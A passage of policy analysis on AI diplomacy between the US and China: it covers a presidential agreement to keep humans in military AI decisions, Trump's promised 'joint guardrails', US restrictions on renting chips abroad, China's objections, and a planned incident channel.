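After the meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop either country from training a more powerful model.

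Donald Trump also announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of their content or timing. The guardrails could in principle cover compute, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors approve American training runs would be hard to reconcile with that position.

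For now, Washington is restricting China's compute unilaterally. The rule on renting chips abroad took effect on November 19, the day the presidents met, and Lin reports that officials issued further guidance on December 1. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States has not offered to limit its own compute in return.

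The planned incident channel could still make sabotage less dangerous by letting one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. But neither government would learn from it how many chips the other has or how few the other now needs.
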